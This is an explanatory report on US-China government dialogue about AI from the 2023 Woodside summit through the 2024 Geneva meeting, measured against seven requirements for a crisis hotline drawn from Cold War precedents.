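# US-China government talks on AI since the 2023 Woodside summit, and how far they have become a crisis channel

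## What a crisis channel is, and which ones the two governments already had

In November 2023, US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would talk about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Officials held one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not lead to an emergency line. Xi and Biden's successor, Donald Trump, did not agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents until September 2026. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the agreement in statements.

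That channel was still a plan on 11 November 2026, when *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that talks in Shenzhen would create it. After the September summit, Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Diplomats faced both questions long before AI, first between Washington and Moscow and later between Washington and Beijing.

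A crisis channel, such as a hotline, is a standing link that two governments can use to reach each other quickly in an emergency, with people ready to answer. A dialogue is a series of scheduled meetings at which officials exchange views. Two governments can keep a dialogue going for years and still have no way to reach each other in an emergency. Most of what the public learns about channels and dialogues comes from readouts, which are summaries a government publishes of its own meetings, in wording the other side may not have agreed to. After the September 2026 summit, for instance, the White House issued a fact sheet and China's foreign ministry issued its own one-page statement.

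A maritime safety agreement between the two countries shows how a dialogue differs from a crisis channel. William Cohen, the US defence secretary, and Gen. Chi Haotian, for China's defence ministry, signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* in Beijing on 19 January 1998. It provides for one meeting a year, normally lasting two or three days, with an agenda set by consensus. An admiral or general leads each delegation, and the suggested topics include search and rescue and how ships communicate when they meet. If a ship of one navy rammed a ship of the other a month after the annual meeting, either side could propose a special meeting through an attaché or a diplomat, but the other side would have to consent. A side that cannot take part must give written notice. No clause requires either side to keep someone on duty or to reply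 within a set time.

### The seven requirements

Washington and Moscow built their hotline because messages had taken too long during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the two governments had to wait while staff decoded and translated what the other had sent. According to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, that experience convinced both of the need for direct communication. On 20 June 1963 they signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). The line was for events moving too fast for "normal consultative procedures", in the words of FAS's *Hotline*, a short history from the Federation of American Scientists, and it was not to be degraded by use for other business. It carried text over a telegraph circuit that ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, according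 to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

The memorandum set out how to send a message but gave almost no guidance on when to send one. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the nuclear arms negotiations that followed, one working group dealt with what the two sides should tell each other after a nuclear incident, and another dealt with improving the line. Each group produced an agreement, and the governments signed both on 30 September 1971. The full text of the agreement on incidents is in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*.

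Five of the seven requirements for a working crisis channel come fairly directly from these texts. The other two, a duty to answer and regular practice, come from what the texts leave out.

1. Named contact points. Each government had to designate the agencies responsible for maintaining the 1963 line, for its reliability and for the timely transmission of messages. Each also promised to keep its end functioning continuously, so a caller knew that some particular office would receive the message at any hour.

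2. A secure link. Both terminals had encoding equipment, and each side prepared the keying tapes that the other needed to decode its messages. The American tapes went to Moscow through the Soviet embassy in Washington, and the Soviet tapes went to Washington through the US embassy in Moscow. If the wire failed, operators were to switch promptly to a radio circuit. The *Annex to the Agreement on Measures to Improve the Direct Communications Link*, from 1971, added satellite circuits and kept the old ones running in the meantime.

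3. Agreed triggers, meaning the kind or severity of event that obliges or entitles a government to use the channel. The 1963 line was for a "time of emergency", which nobody defined. In 1971 the two governments undertook to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on missile warning systems or signs of interference with those systems, wherever such an event could create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised advance notice of missile launches that would leave national territory in the other's direction.

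4. Agreed message content. Here the texts are thinner. In 1963 the sides agreed that Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English. The 1971 agreement distinguishes notifications, other information and requests for information, and each trigger roughly fixes the subject of the first message. Neither text lists the facts a message must contain.

5. A duty to answer. Neither text has one. The 1963 memorandum obliges a government to deliver an incoming message promptly to its leader, who may then ignore it. Under Article 5 of the 1971 agreement a government may ask for information about an unexplained nuclear incident, and no clause obliges the other to supply it.

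6. Authority to act. Messages on the 1963 line went to the head of government, the person who could decide. The 1971 agreement went further and committed the side whose weapon was involved to try at once to render it harmless or destroy it. An officer who picks up the phone but can neither decide anything nor wake someone who can does not meet this requirement.

7. Regular practice. The 1963 memorandum speaks of maintenance and reliability without prescribing drills. The practice came later and is clearest in the nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement. Their staff, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) describe, test the line with human contact every two hours, and they can also send messages that no treaty calls for.

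The US-Soviet hotline worked without a written duty to answer. Carla Freeman and Alison McFarland, two China specialists, count dozens of uses during the Cold War and quote Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary in 1983, calling the link "invaluable in major crises" (Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*). It is harder to establish how much such links reduce the risk of war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centres have proven their worth but concede that their contribution is difficult to measure.

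### The links between Washington and Beijing

By 2023 the United States and China had several links of their own, of which four matter most here.

| Link | Date | Purpose | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line | Agreed October 1997, opened May 1998 | Direct contact between the two presidents | Crisis channel |
| Maritime safety talks | Agreed in principle October 1997, signed January 1998 | Preventing accidents between ships and aircraft | Dialogue |
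| Defence telephone link | Agreed February 2008, video added 2015 | Contact between the defence ministries | Crisis channel |
| Cyber contact | Agreed 2015, in place 2016 | Cybercrime and related issues | Crisis channel for one subject |

The leaders' line grew out of the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996, when China fired missiles near the island and the United States sent two naval battle groups. Bill Clinton and China's then president, Jiang Zemin, agreed on the line in Washington, and the White House's *Joint U.S.-China Statement* (1997), dated 29 October, mentions it in one sentence. Clinton said at the time that it would let them confer "at a moment's notice", as recorded in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997). The first call came on Memorial Day 1998, weeks after India tested nuclear weapons. Clinton and Jiang talked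 about South Asia for 40 minutes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China*.

A month later the two presidents met in Beijing and affirmed that the line was useful for consultation on global, regional and bilateral issues, including economic ones, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). That purpose is much broader than the "time of emergency" of 1963. It makes the line easy to use when relations are good, but gives neither president a reason to think that a particular event obliges him to use it.

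The defence telephone link took longer. US officials first proposed a military hotline in the early 2000s, but the two sides agreed on one only in February 2008. In 2014 they reached a nonbinding understanding to notify each other of major military activities, and in 2015 they added video calls to the link and made it a means of passing on those notices. The cyber hotline followed a 2015 agreement between the governments, and Freeman and McFarland date it to 2016. RSIS also counts a space hotline. In 2020 the two sides set up a Crisis Communications Working Group.

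### How the links performed

The leaders' line had its first hard test within a year of opening. In May 1999, American aircraft taking part in NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by accident according to Washington. Clinton tried to telephone, but Jiang refused the call until the night of 14 May, about a week after the bombing. According to *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Jiang used the call to demand a full investigation. China also suspended military contacts. The delay may have done little harm, since the bombing was over and no second strike was coming, but a leader who needed to find out whether one was coming would have waited just as long.

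The maritime talks were meant to prevent accidents like the collision of 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter hit a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft, which had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. Accounts of what followed differ, but in all of them Washington went hours without an answer while China held the American crew. Pacific Forum (2022), a Honolulu research institute, reports that nobody used the leaders' line and that China answered no calls for 24 hours; John Keefe, who then worked at the US embassy in Beijing, called it "the day of phone calls not returned". Freeman and McFarland say the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, waited 12 hours for the foreign ministry to respond to his call. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* includes a recollection that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang and failed.

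The defence telephone link was no more useful in 2016, when a Chinese vessel seized an unmanned American underwater vehicle in the South China Sea. The crew acknowledged US radio messages asking for the vehicle's return, then ignored them. Neither ministry seems to have tried the link. According to Pacific Forum, officials were by then using it regularly, but only for routine business. Routine calls keep the equipment working and the numbers current, but they don't give officials practice at getting a decision from the other capital in a crisis.

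The one clear success came in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese officials feared that Trump might manufacture a military crisis before the US election. Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior American officer, used the defence telephone link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Track-two dialogue, which is talks between scholars, former officials and others who do not represent their governments, also helped, because participants had already told the Pentagon about the Chinese fears.

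When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, both tried to call their Chinese counterparts, but the calls went unanswered. On 5 August, in the same week, China's foreign ministry called off the theatre commanders' talks, the defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings as a penalty for the visit. This left fewer people on either side with a regular reason to speak to each other.

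Six months later the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the continental United States. Austin called Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defence minister, over the defence telephone link, but Wei refused the call. American officials had understood that the link existed for this sort of event. China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. The equipment worked and China had an office to receive the request, but nothing obliged China to talk. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that week that the difficulty of reaching China's military in a crisis was "really dangerous", as Fortune (2023) reported.

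### Why the calls went unanswered

One explanation is that senior officers of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, are not allowed to speak to foreign militaries during a crisis on their own authority, according to Pacific Forum. Freeman and McFarland add that a lower-ranking official who talked directly to a foreign government would risk accusations of foreign influence, so nobody wants to speak until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days.

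The other explanation is that Beijing often does not want the call to succeed. Fortune reported that Chinese leaders suspect Americans of using hotlines to escape the consequences of their own provocations. The title of Freeman and McFarland's article refers to a related worry, that a hotline is like a seatbelt for a speeding driver and makes Washington more willing to run risks near China's coast. Chinese strategists have also written about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a prompt, reassuring phone call would give up some of that opportunity. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Beijing is less free to be open than Moscow was because China, unlike the Soviet Union, is not roughly the military equal of the United States.

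The evidence favours a mixture of two explanations, a lack of authority and deliberate choice. If authority were the whole problem, the 2020 call should have failed too. It went through when Chinese officials feared an American attack and wanted reassurance, whereas during the balloon incident Washington wanted to talk. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* also treats China's reluctance as calculated, and notes that Beijing has agreed to a hotline between its Southern Theater Command and the Vietnamese navy.

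How much a better design could help depends on which explanation matters more. The risk researcher Christian Ruhl, whose proposal Freeman and McFarland discuss, favours a text-only line on which the receiving side could confirm that a message had arrived without formally replying. A duty officer could send that confirmation without committing anyone, so it would ease the problem of authority but do little if the leadership prefers silence. Freeman and McFarland advise Washington to keep negotiating channels for their routine uses but to stop counting on them in a crisis.

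China called off three sets of military talks with the United States in August 2022. They were still suspended when Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023 and agreed to restore military contacts.

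## What Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023

Biden and Xi talked for about four hours on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country house in Woodside, during the week of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Their governments had released a joint text on climate beforehand but published no joint text on the meeting, so the AI agreement is recorded only in each side's own account.

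### The wording

The American accounts are the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) and *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), which records what Biden told reporters that afternoon. China's readout appeared in English as the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). The ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023) contains the list of outcomes that Wang, the foreign minister, gave the press. ChinaTalk's newsletter post *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* provides the original Chinese wording with a translation.

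| Account | Verb | What would happen | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US readout | "affirmed the need" | Government talks | Address the risks of advanced AI and improve AI safety |
| Biden to reporters | "get our experts together" | Discussion among experts | Risk and safety issues |
| Chinese readout, English | "agreed to promote and strengthen" | Dialogue and cooperation in various areas, including government talks on AI | None |
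| Chinese readout, Chinese | "establish" (建立) | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI | None |
| Wang's list | "agreed to establish" | Government talks on AI | None |

The American readout states a purpose for the talks but contains no commitment to set anything up. Read strictly, it records an opinion that the two men shared. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) called the Chinese statement vaguer in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The Chinese statement is vaguer about the purpose, but its verb is firmer. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also published a separate two-sentence item on the AI talks, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

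Chinese officials also treated AI as a field for cooperation. In their readout, Xi names AI and climate change as emerging areas of common interest, and Biden says he is ready to strengthen cooperation on AI. The American readout includes no such remark by Biden. Whether the talks focused on risk or cooperation mattered in practice because Washington was restricting exports of advanced technology to China, and Xi complained about those controls at the summit. In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, a newsletter issue published the day before the summit, Bishop (2023) reported hearing that Beijing wanted an AI working group partly to raise that complaint.

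None of these accounts mentions a hotline for AI or an event that would oblige one government to contact the other. They give no date for a first meeting, no frequency of meetings and no lead agency, and they do not mention weapons in connection with AI. The AI agreement met none of the seven requirements for a crisis channel, but the two leaders had promised only a dialogue.

The closest thing to an emergency commitment that day was oral and concerned phone calls between the leaders. Biden told reporters that if either man had a concern about anything between the two countries or in the region, he should pick up the phone, "and we'll take the call". Biden said Xi had raised the idea. This is roughly the duty to answer that the older links lacked, but it appears in neither government's readout. According to both readouts, the leaders stressed open lines of communication, and the Chinese one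 adds that they would continue their regular contact.

### What a readout commits a government to

A readout creates no legal obligation and, unlike the 1963 hotline memorandum or the 1998 maritime safety agreement, is not signed. A binding promise on AI would have been difficult for Biden anyway. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) points out that US law arguably prevents a president from accepting a binding restriction on AI without Congress.

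The readouts mattered in practice because American and Chinese officials who wanted a meeting on AI could now cite a sentence their own president had approved. Both governments also published a promise that their teams would follow up. AI's position was still slightly weak, because the American readout lists ten subjects for continuing working-level consultations, including arms control, export control enforcement, agriculture and disability issues, but not AI.

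The two readouts' passages on climate and on the principles of the relationship match almost word for word, so diplomats had evidently negotiated that language together. The AI passages differ, probably because the leaders agreed to talk and each government then described the talks as it preferred, leaving their purpose to be settled in later diplomacy.

### The pledge that did not come

On the Saturday before the summit, a story in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, had raised much larger hopes. Citing two unnamed sources, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

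There were reasons to doubt it at the time. On 9 November American officials told reporters not to expect a long list of results and called AI only a possible topic, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023). Bishop wrote that a pledge would shock him. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the news site Semafor that he doubted either country would give up autonomous drones that its forces already had, and that he thought a nuclear agreement more likely. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) correctly forecast that the result would be a formal channel for talks, with officials taking part.

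After the summit, a senior American official told reporters that the two sides were "not yet ready" for a declaration or framework on AI, according to the headline notes in investingLive's *China's Xi says he has no plans of China military action* (2023). The two sides also did not set up formal discussions on AI in nuclear command. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would instead keep talking with Wang. The newspaper's sources may have known what Washington was asking for and wrongly thought Beijing had accepted it.

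Lawfare's explanation for the failure is that the two governments had hardly discussed military AI with each other before, and that Washington had nothing left to offer in return. The US government had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. An agreement would have given China a promise it already had, and China tended to distrust US proposals. Other governments hesitated too. In February 2023 the United States included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in a draft declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to endorse, but it had removed the sentence by November because the wording threatened to become an obstacle.

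The first difficulty with autonomous weapons was defining them. Beijing tends to count only weapons that operate without any human oversight and cannot be switched off once launched, as Breaking Defense explains. China can support a ban on those and still keep nearly every drone a military might want to build. An American negotiator agreeing to the same wording would have had to ask which weapons it covered, and the two governments had no forum to settle that.

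The nuclear half of the expected pledge did come a year later, in the November 2024 statement on human control. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan described the statement as the first of its kind between the two countries.

### AI beside the restored military contacts

AI was a minor item at Woodside. Wang counted more than 20 outcomes, and senior American officials said the most important was China's promise to act against the ingredients of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, according to Bloomberg News' *Biden and Xi strike deals on military communications, fentanyl, AI* (2023). Military contacts were the other priority. The Americans had raised the subject in nearly every conversation with Chinese officials that year, but the Chinese had been reluctant. When Wang visited Washington in October, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told him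 that a Chinese jet had recently come within ten feet of an American B-52 bomber, the same distance as the width of the table between them.

At Woodside, China agreed to resume high-level military communication and the three sets of talks it had called off in August 2022: the defence policy talks, the maritime safety meetings and telephone calls between theatre commanders. The Chinese readout says that the high-level communication, the policy talks and the maritime meetings would resume "on the basis of equality and respect", a phrase that is not in the American one. China had no defence minister at the time, so the US defence secretary could not meet his counterpart until China appointed one.

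Isaac Kardon, who wrote the military part of the Carnegie commentary, argued that Beijing withholds military contacts to show displeasure and later offers their return as a concession, and that Woodside fitted this pattern. He thought the restored links might make an accident less likely to escalate but would do little about deliberate escalation, and he called it a "heroic assumption" that China's military would answer the phone in a crisis. Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under Barack Obama, had encountered the same bargaining a decade earlier. ChinaTalk quotes her as saying that when Americans proposed a hotline or rules for encounters at sea, Chinese officers asked for something in return, such as an end to complaints about Taiwan or human rights.

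Neither readout explains why AI went to a separate civilian track, but there is a fair amount of indirect evidence. Wang's list puts the AI talks under global governance, next to climate, and the military contacts under a different heading. The Chinese agencies competing to lead on AI abroad were civilian. The Cyberspace Administration of China wrote most of the domestic rules, and the Ministry of Science and Technology had just led the Chinese delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit. Washington had also approached China about military AI several times before. Matt Sheehan, who wrote the AI part of the Carnegie commentary, told Semafor that American diplomats had come away with the impression that the Chinese side was not seriously engaging.

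Chinese scholars also preferred civilian subjects. In *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么*, an essay available in translation from CSIS, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing saw some consensus on basic principles for AI in defence but expected more from talks about crime, terrorism and the social effects of AI. In 2023, Beijing was probably willing to attend only a civilian dialogue.

That choice had a drawback. American officials told Bloomberg News that the dialogue was meant to stop AI from being deployed in ways that could destabilise global security, and much of that danger comes from military use. Yet neither readout connected the AI talks to the military links. A commander alarmed by the other side's AI-guided drone could ask to speak to his counterpart, but the two militaries had no agreed way of describing the problem. Keeping the talks civilian also gave them only limited protection from politics,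 since counternarcotics cooperation was civilian too and, by Biden's account, had been on hold for years.

### Unofficial groundwork

American and Chinese experts were discussing AI in track-two dialogues well before Woodside. Brookings and Tsinghua have run one on AI and security since 2019. Shortly before the summit, Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Semafor that think tanks and experts from both countries had been discussing AI.

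China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that past expert exchanges clarified terminology, reviewed case studies and simulated conflicts involving AI, and rates the simulations as especially valuable. Clarifying terminology is useful preparation for a crisis channel, since two duty officers who use "autonomous" in different senses will misread each other's messages. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, who took part in such exchanges, told Magnier in *Nuclear weapons and poison pills* that both sides in her sessions were intent on defining an autonomous weapon and working out what a human in the loop means for weapons of mass destruction.

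It is much harder to show that any of this influenced the governments. Lu was speaking in early 2024, after the summit, and was describing her own meetings. The Woodside readouts mention no unofficial dialogue and use none of this vocabulary. Magnier notes that unofficial talks often precede official ones, but that order doesn't show influence here, because they may both have been responses to the sudden public interest in AI that year. The experts had at least drafted definitions that officials could borrow.

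### Six months to a first meeting

The two governments acted faster on the other Woodside agreements. General Charles Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, held a video meeting with his Chinese counterpart on 21 December, five weeks after the summit, and the defence policy talks took place in early January. Sullivan and Wang met for about 12 hours in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024 and announced that the counternarcotics working group would start on 30 January.

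The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions "next steps" towards an AI dialogue in the spring, but in the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024), an official told reporters that there was no date yet. A Chinese newspaper account, Asia News Network's *Beijing and Washington make detailed plans for official contacts, collaboration* (2024), was more upbeat and counted AI among the areas for which the two sides had made detailed plans. Part of the delay is understandable, because officials only had to restart the military talks, while for AI they had to decide what to discuss and who should attend.

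Biden and Xi discussed AI again by telephone on 2 April 2024, along with military communications, as NY1 (2024) reported. Blinken met Wang in Beijing on 26 April and said afterwards that the first AI talks would take place in the coming weeks. In May Washington announced that the talks would be held in Geneva on 14 May, with a delegation drawn from civilian departments. The announcement said the leaders had "noted" the need to address AI risks, whereas the White House's Woodside readout had said "affirmed". The change was probably careless, but the White House did not need Chinese approval to make it.

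American officials kept expectations low. Before the meeting, an anonymous official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) said that the talks would cover the risk and safety of advanced systems and aim to exchange views, with no particular deliverables. The official declined to say how likely the two governments were to promise that AI would never decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

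## The Geneva meeting of May 2024

American and Chinese officials met for seven hours at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, with roughly nine people on each side (The Japan Times, 2024). It was the only meeting of the AI dialogue that Biden and Xi had promised at Woodside.

### The two delegations

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American side. Chhabra handled technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that advises the president on foreign policy, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Chinese readout names Yang, but the American one, which the White House published on 15 May, does not. Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on WeChat, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter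 on Chinese technology policy, translated it.

| Field | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Department of State | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Staff close to the leadership | NSC | Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| Economy, technology and regulation | Department of Commerce | National Development and Reform Commission (the state planner), Ministry of Science and Technology, Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
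| Defence | None | None |

Neither list includes a defence ministry, though American officials had told reporters that the delegates would discuss the role of AI in the military and national security, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). In a Reuters story carried by TechCentral, one official complained that China's rapid deployment of AI, including by its military, often undermined American and allied security. The Americans were therefore taking a partly military complaint to Chinese diplomats, planners and regulators, none of whom were responsible for the armed forces. The lists name agencies rather than people, so a military officer on loan to the NSC could have attended, but neither government mentioned one.

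By choosing Yang, Beijing put the foreign ministry's North America department in charge of the talks. A second Geopolitechs post pointed out that negotiations on global AI governance belong to the ministry's arms control department. Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of managing relations with Washington, much like talks on climate, with AI safety a secondary concern.

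Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The published lists only partly match this account, because four of China's six bodies deal with technology, industry or regulation. But the lists don't record who did most of the talking, and Singer may well be right about that.

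### What each side wanted

On the Friday before the meeting, American officials told reporters to expect no deliverables and said they wanted to tell China directly what worried them. They ruled out joint research and said American "technology protection policies" were "not up for negotiation". One official said the two countries were competing to shape the rules for AI but might find some that every country could accept.

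The same briefing called the meeting a way of "opening a channel for communication". In context, this meant a conversation between officials, and nobody at the briefing mentioned emergencies. A 2026 newspaper article, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, describes Xi and Wang at Woodside as convinced that the two governments needed "a red phone for AI in case of emergencies", and treats Geneva as the start of that effort. If the leaders did want such a line in 2023, none of the public statements around the Geneva meeting reflect it.

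The two governments also announced different agendas. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) gives only one subject, how each government understands and addresses the risks of advanced AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese foreign ministry said both sides had agreed to discuss three subjects: the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern". The third item allowed Yang to raise export controls without departing from the agenda.

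Geopolitechs described a similar split at unofficial meetings over the preceding months. American experts kept asking whether China took seriously the catastrophic risks of advanced models, such as their use in making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most Chinese experts were more concerned with their country's right to develop AI. They also doubted that Washington would regulate its own industry, since Congress had passed no AI law and Biden's executive order might not survive the coming election. Some thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to watermark AI output and put their models through safety evaluations.

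### The seven hours

*Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) reported that the two sides planned to compare what they meant by "risk" and "safety", explain their domestic rules and discuss international governance. The readouts confirm that they explained their domestic approaches, but no account of the meeting includes a definition of either term that both delegations accepted.

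Four people who attended told the newspaper in 2026 that the Americans had arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. The Chinese delegates treated the danger of AI escaping human control as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The high hopes seem inconsistent with the Friday briefing, at which officials had promised very little. Officials may have privately hoped for more than they admitted to reporters, or the attendees may have remembered more disappointment than they felt at the time.

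Participants and officials disagree about why the Chinese side reacted this way. Sullivan, who oversaw the policy but was not a listed delegate, thinks the lack of interest was largely sincere. He told the newspaper that Chinese leaders cared about spreading AI through their economy, so loss of control seemed abstract to them, and that they tended to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Chinese officials were as unaware of the risks as they claimed, because Chinese technologists follow the American industry closely. But his evidence is mostly about engineers, who can worry about a risk that the foreign ministry has no instructions to discuss.

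The reports about nuclear weapons are harder to reconcile. The Japan Times wrote that both sides stressed a shared desire to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. The Washington Times (2024) reported that China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces at the Geneva talks, based on remarks Chhabra made a month later at the Council on Foreign Relations. But the rejection is the newspaper's paraphrase, and the words it quotes from Chhabra only restate Washington's existing position on human control of nuclear weapons. Both reports could be true if the Chinese delegates agreed that such a war would be a disaster but would not accept Washington's wording on how to prevent it. In Lima, six months after the Geneva talks, Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

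Each side also brought a complaint. The Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but never said in public what they meant. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, note that Watson, the NSC spokesperson, did not elaborate, and describe China's use of AI in surveillance as background. Geopolitechs guessed that the Americans meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and thought they were partly addressing voters at home. The Friday briefing suggests that the complaint also covered military uses. The accusation was too vague to be of much use in designing a crisis channel, because it did not identify any act by China that would have justified an urgent call.

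China complained about American "restrictions and pressure" on its AI sector. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, uses "suppression" instead of "pressure", which is closer to the original 打压. The most obvious target of the complaint was the US export controls on advanced chips. Biden had also signed an order in August 2023 restricting American investment in Chinese AI, and Reuters had reported just before the meeting that his administration was considering limits on China's access to the most advanced American models. Officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, attended the meeting but had no mandate to negotiate over the complaint.

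### The two readouts compared

The governments published separate summaries the next day and no joint statement, as the American briefers had predicted.

| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the event | A meeting on AI risk and safety | The "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue |
| Link to Woodside | The leaders affirmed a need to convene government experts on the risks of advanced AI | Both sides reaffirmed the leaders' "important consensus" |
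| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance, other concerns, and using AI for economic and social development |
| International rules | Continue building global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A leading role for the United Nations, with a global framework and standards |
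| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI sector |
| Shared conclusion | None | AI brings both opportunities and risks |
| Next step | The United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication | Continue implementing the leaders' consensus |

After one sentence on the exchange of views, the American readout's account of the discussion covers only what the United States reiterated, underscored, raised and affirmed. It records no joint conclusion. The line about open communication is an American position, with no sign that China agreed. The Chinese readout does include a shared conclusion, that AI brings both opportunities and risks, but hardly any government would dispute this.

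The texts differ most on who should write the rules. China wanted the UN to take the lead, which Keaten and Chan observe could sideline the United States. The Americans spoke only of consensus and, in Geopolitechs' reading, avoided definite words such as "rules" and "standards".

Neither readout gives a date for another meeting, but the phrase "first meeting" in the Chinese readout implies a second. Geopolitechs took the two readouts together as a sign that another meeting was likely.

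### Geneva against the seven requirements

The meeting partly met one of the seven requirements for a crisis channel, which was to have named contact points. Chhabra, Center and Yang now knew who handled AI in the other government, and a diplomat with a question could have started with them. But neither government designated an office to receive urgent messages, and the American contacts were temporary. Chhabra worked on Biden's White House staff, which would leave with the president in January 2025, and Center was only an acting official.

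Public accounts of the meeting mention no secure link, triggers or duty to answer. The planned comparison of how each side used "risk" and "safety" could have led to agreed message content, but it produced no shared glossary. More than two years later, the former American diplomat Kimmel still warned in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the two governments might use the same terms to mean different things.

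Both delegations were fairly well connected to senior officials. Chhabra reported to Sullivan, and Wang headed the party office represented in the Chinese delegation, so each side could pass a message up to an official who spoke regularly with the other's leadership. But neither government gave its delegates the power to order a response in an emergency. Regular practice would have required at least a second meeting.

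The low score is unsurprising for a dialogue, but it means that if an AI system had caused a serious accident on 15 May, officials in Washington would have had to use the older links or find a way to telephone Yang.

### Was it worth holding?

Sullivan has made the best-informed case that the meeting was worthwhile. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), he concedes that Geneva produced no significant results but calls it an important step because it was the first meeting of its kind. He adds that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He does not name those areas and neither readout lists them, so outsiders cannot tell how much the delegates agreed.

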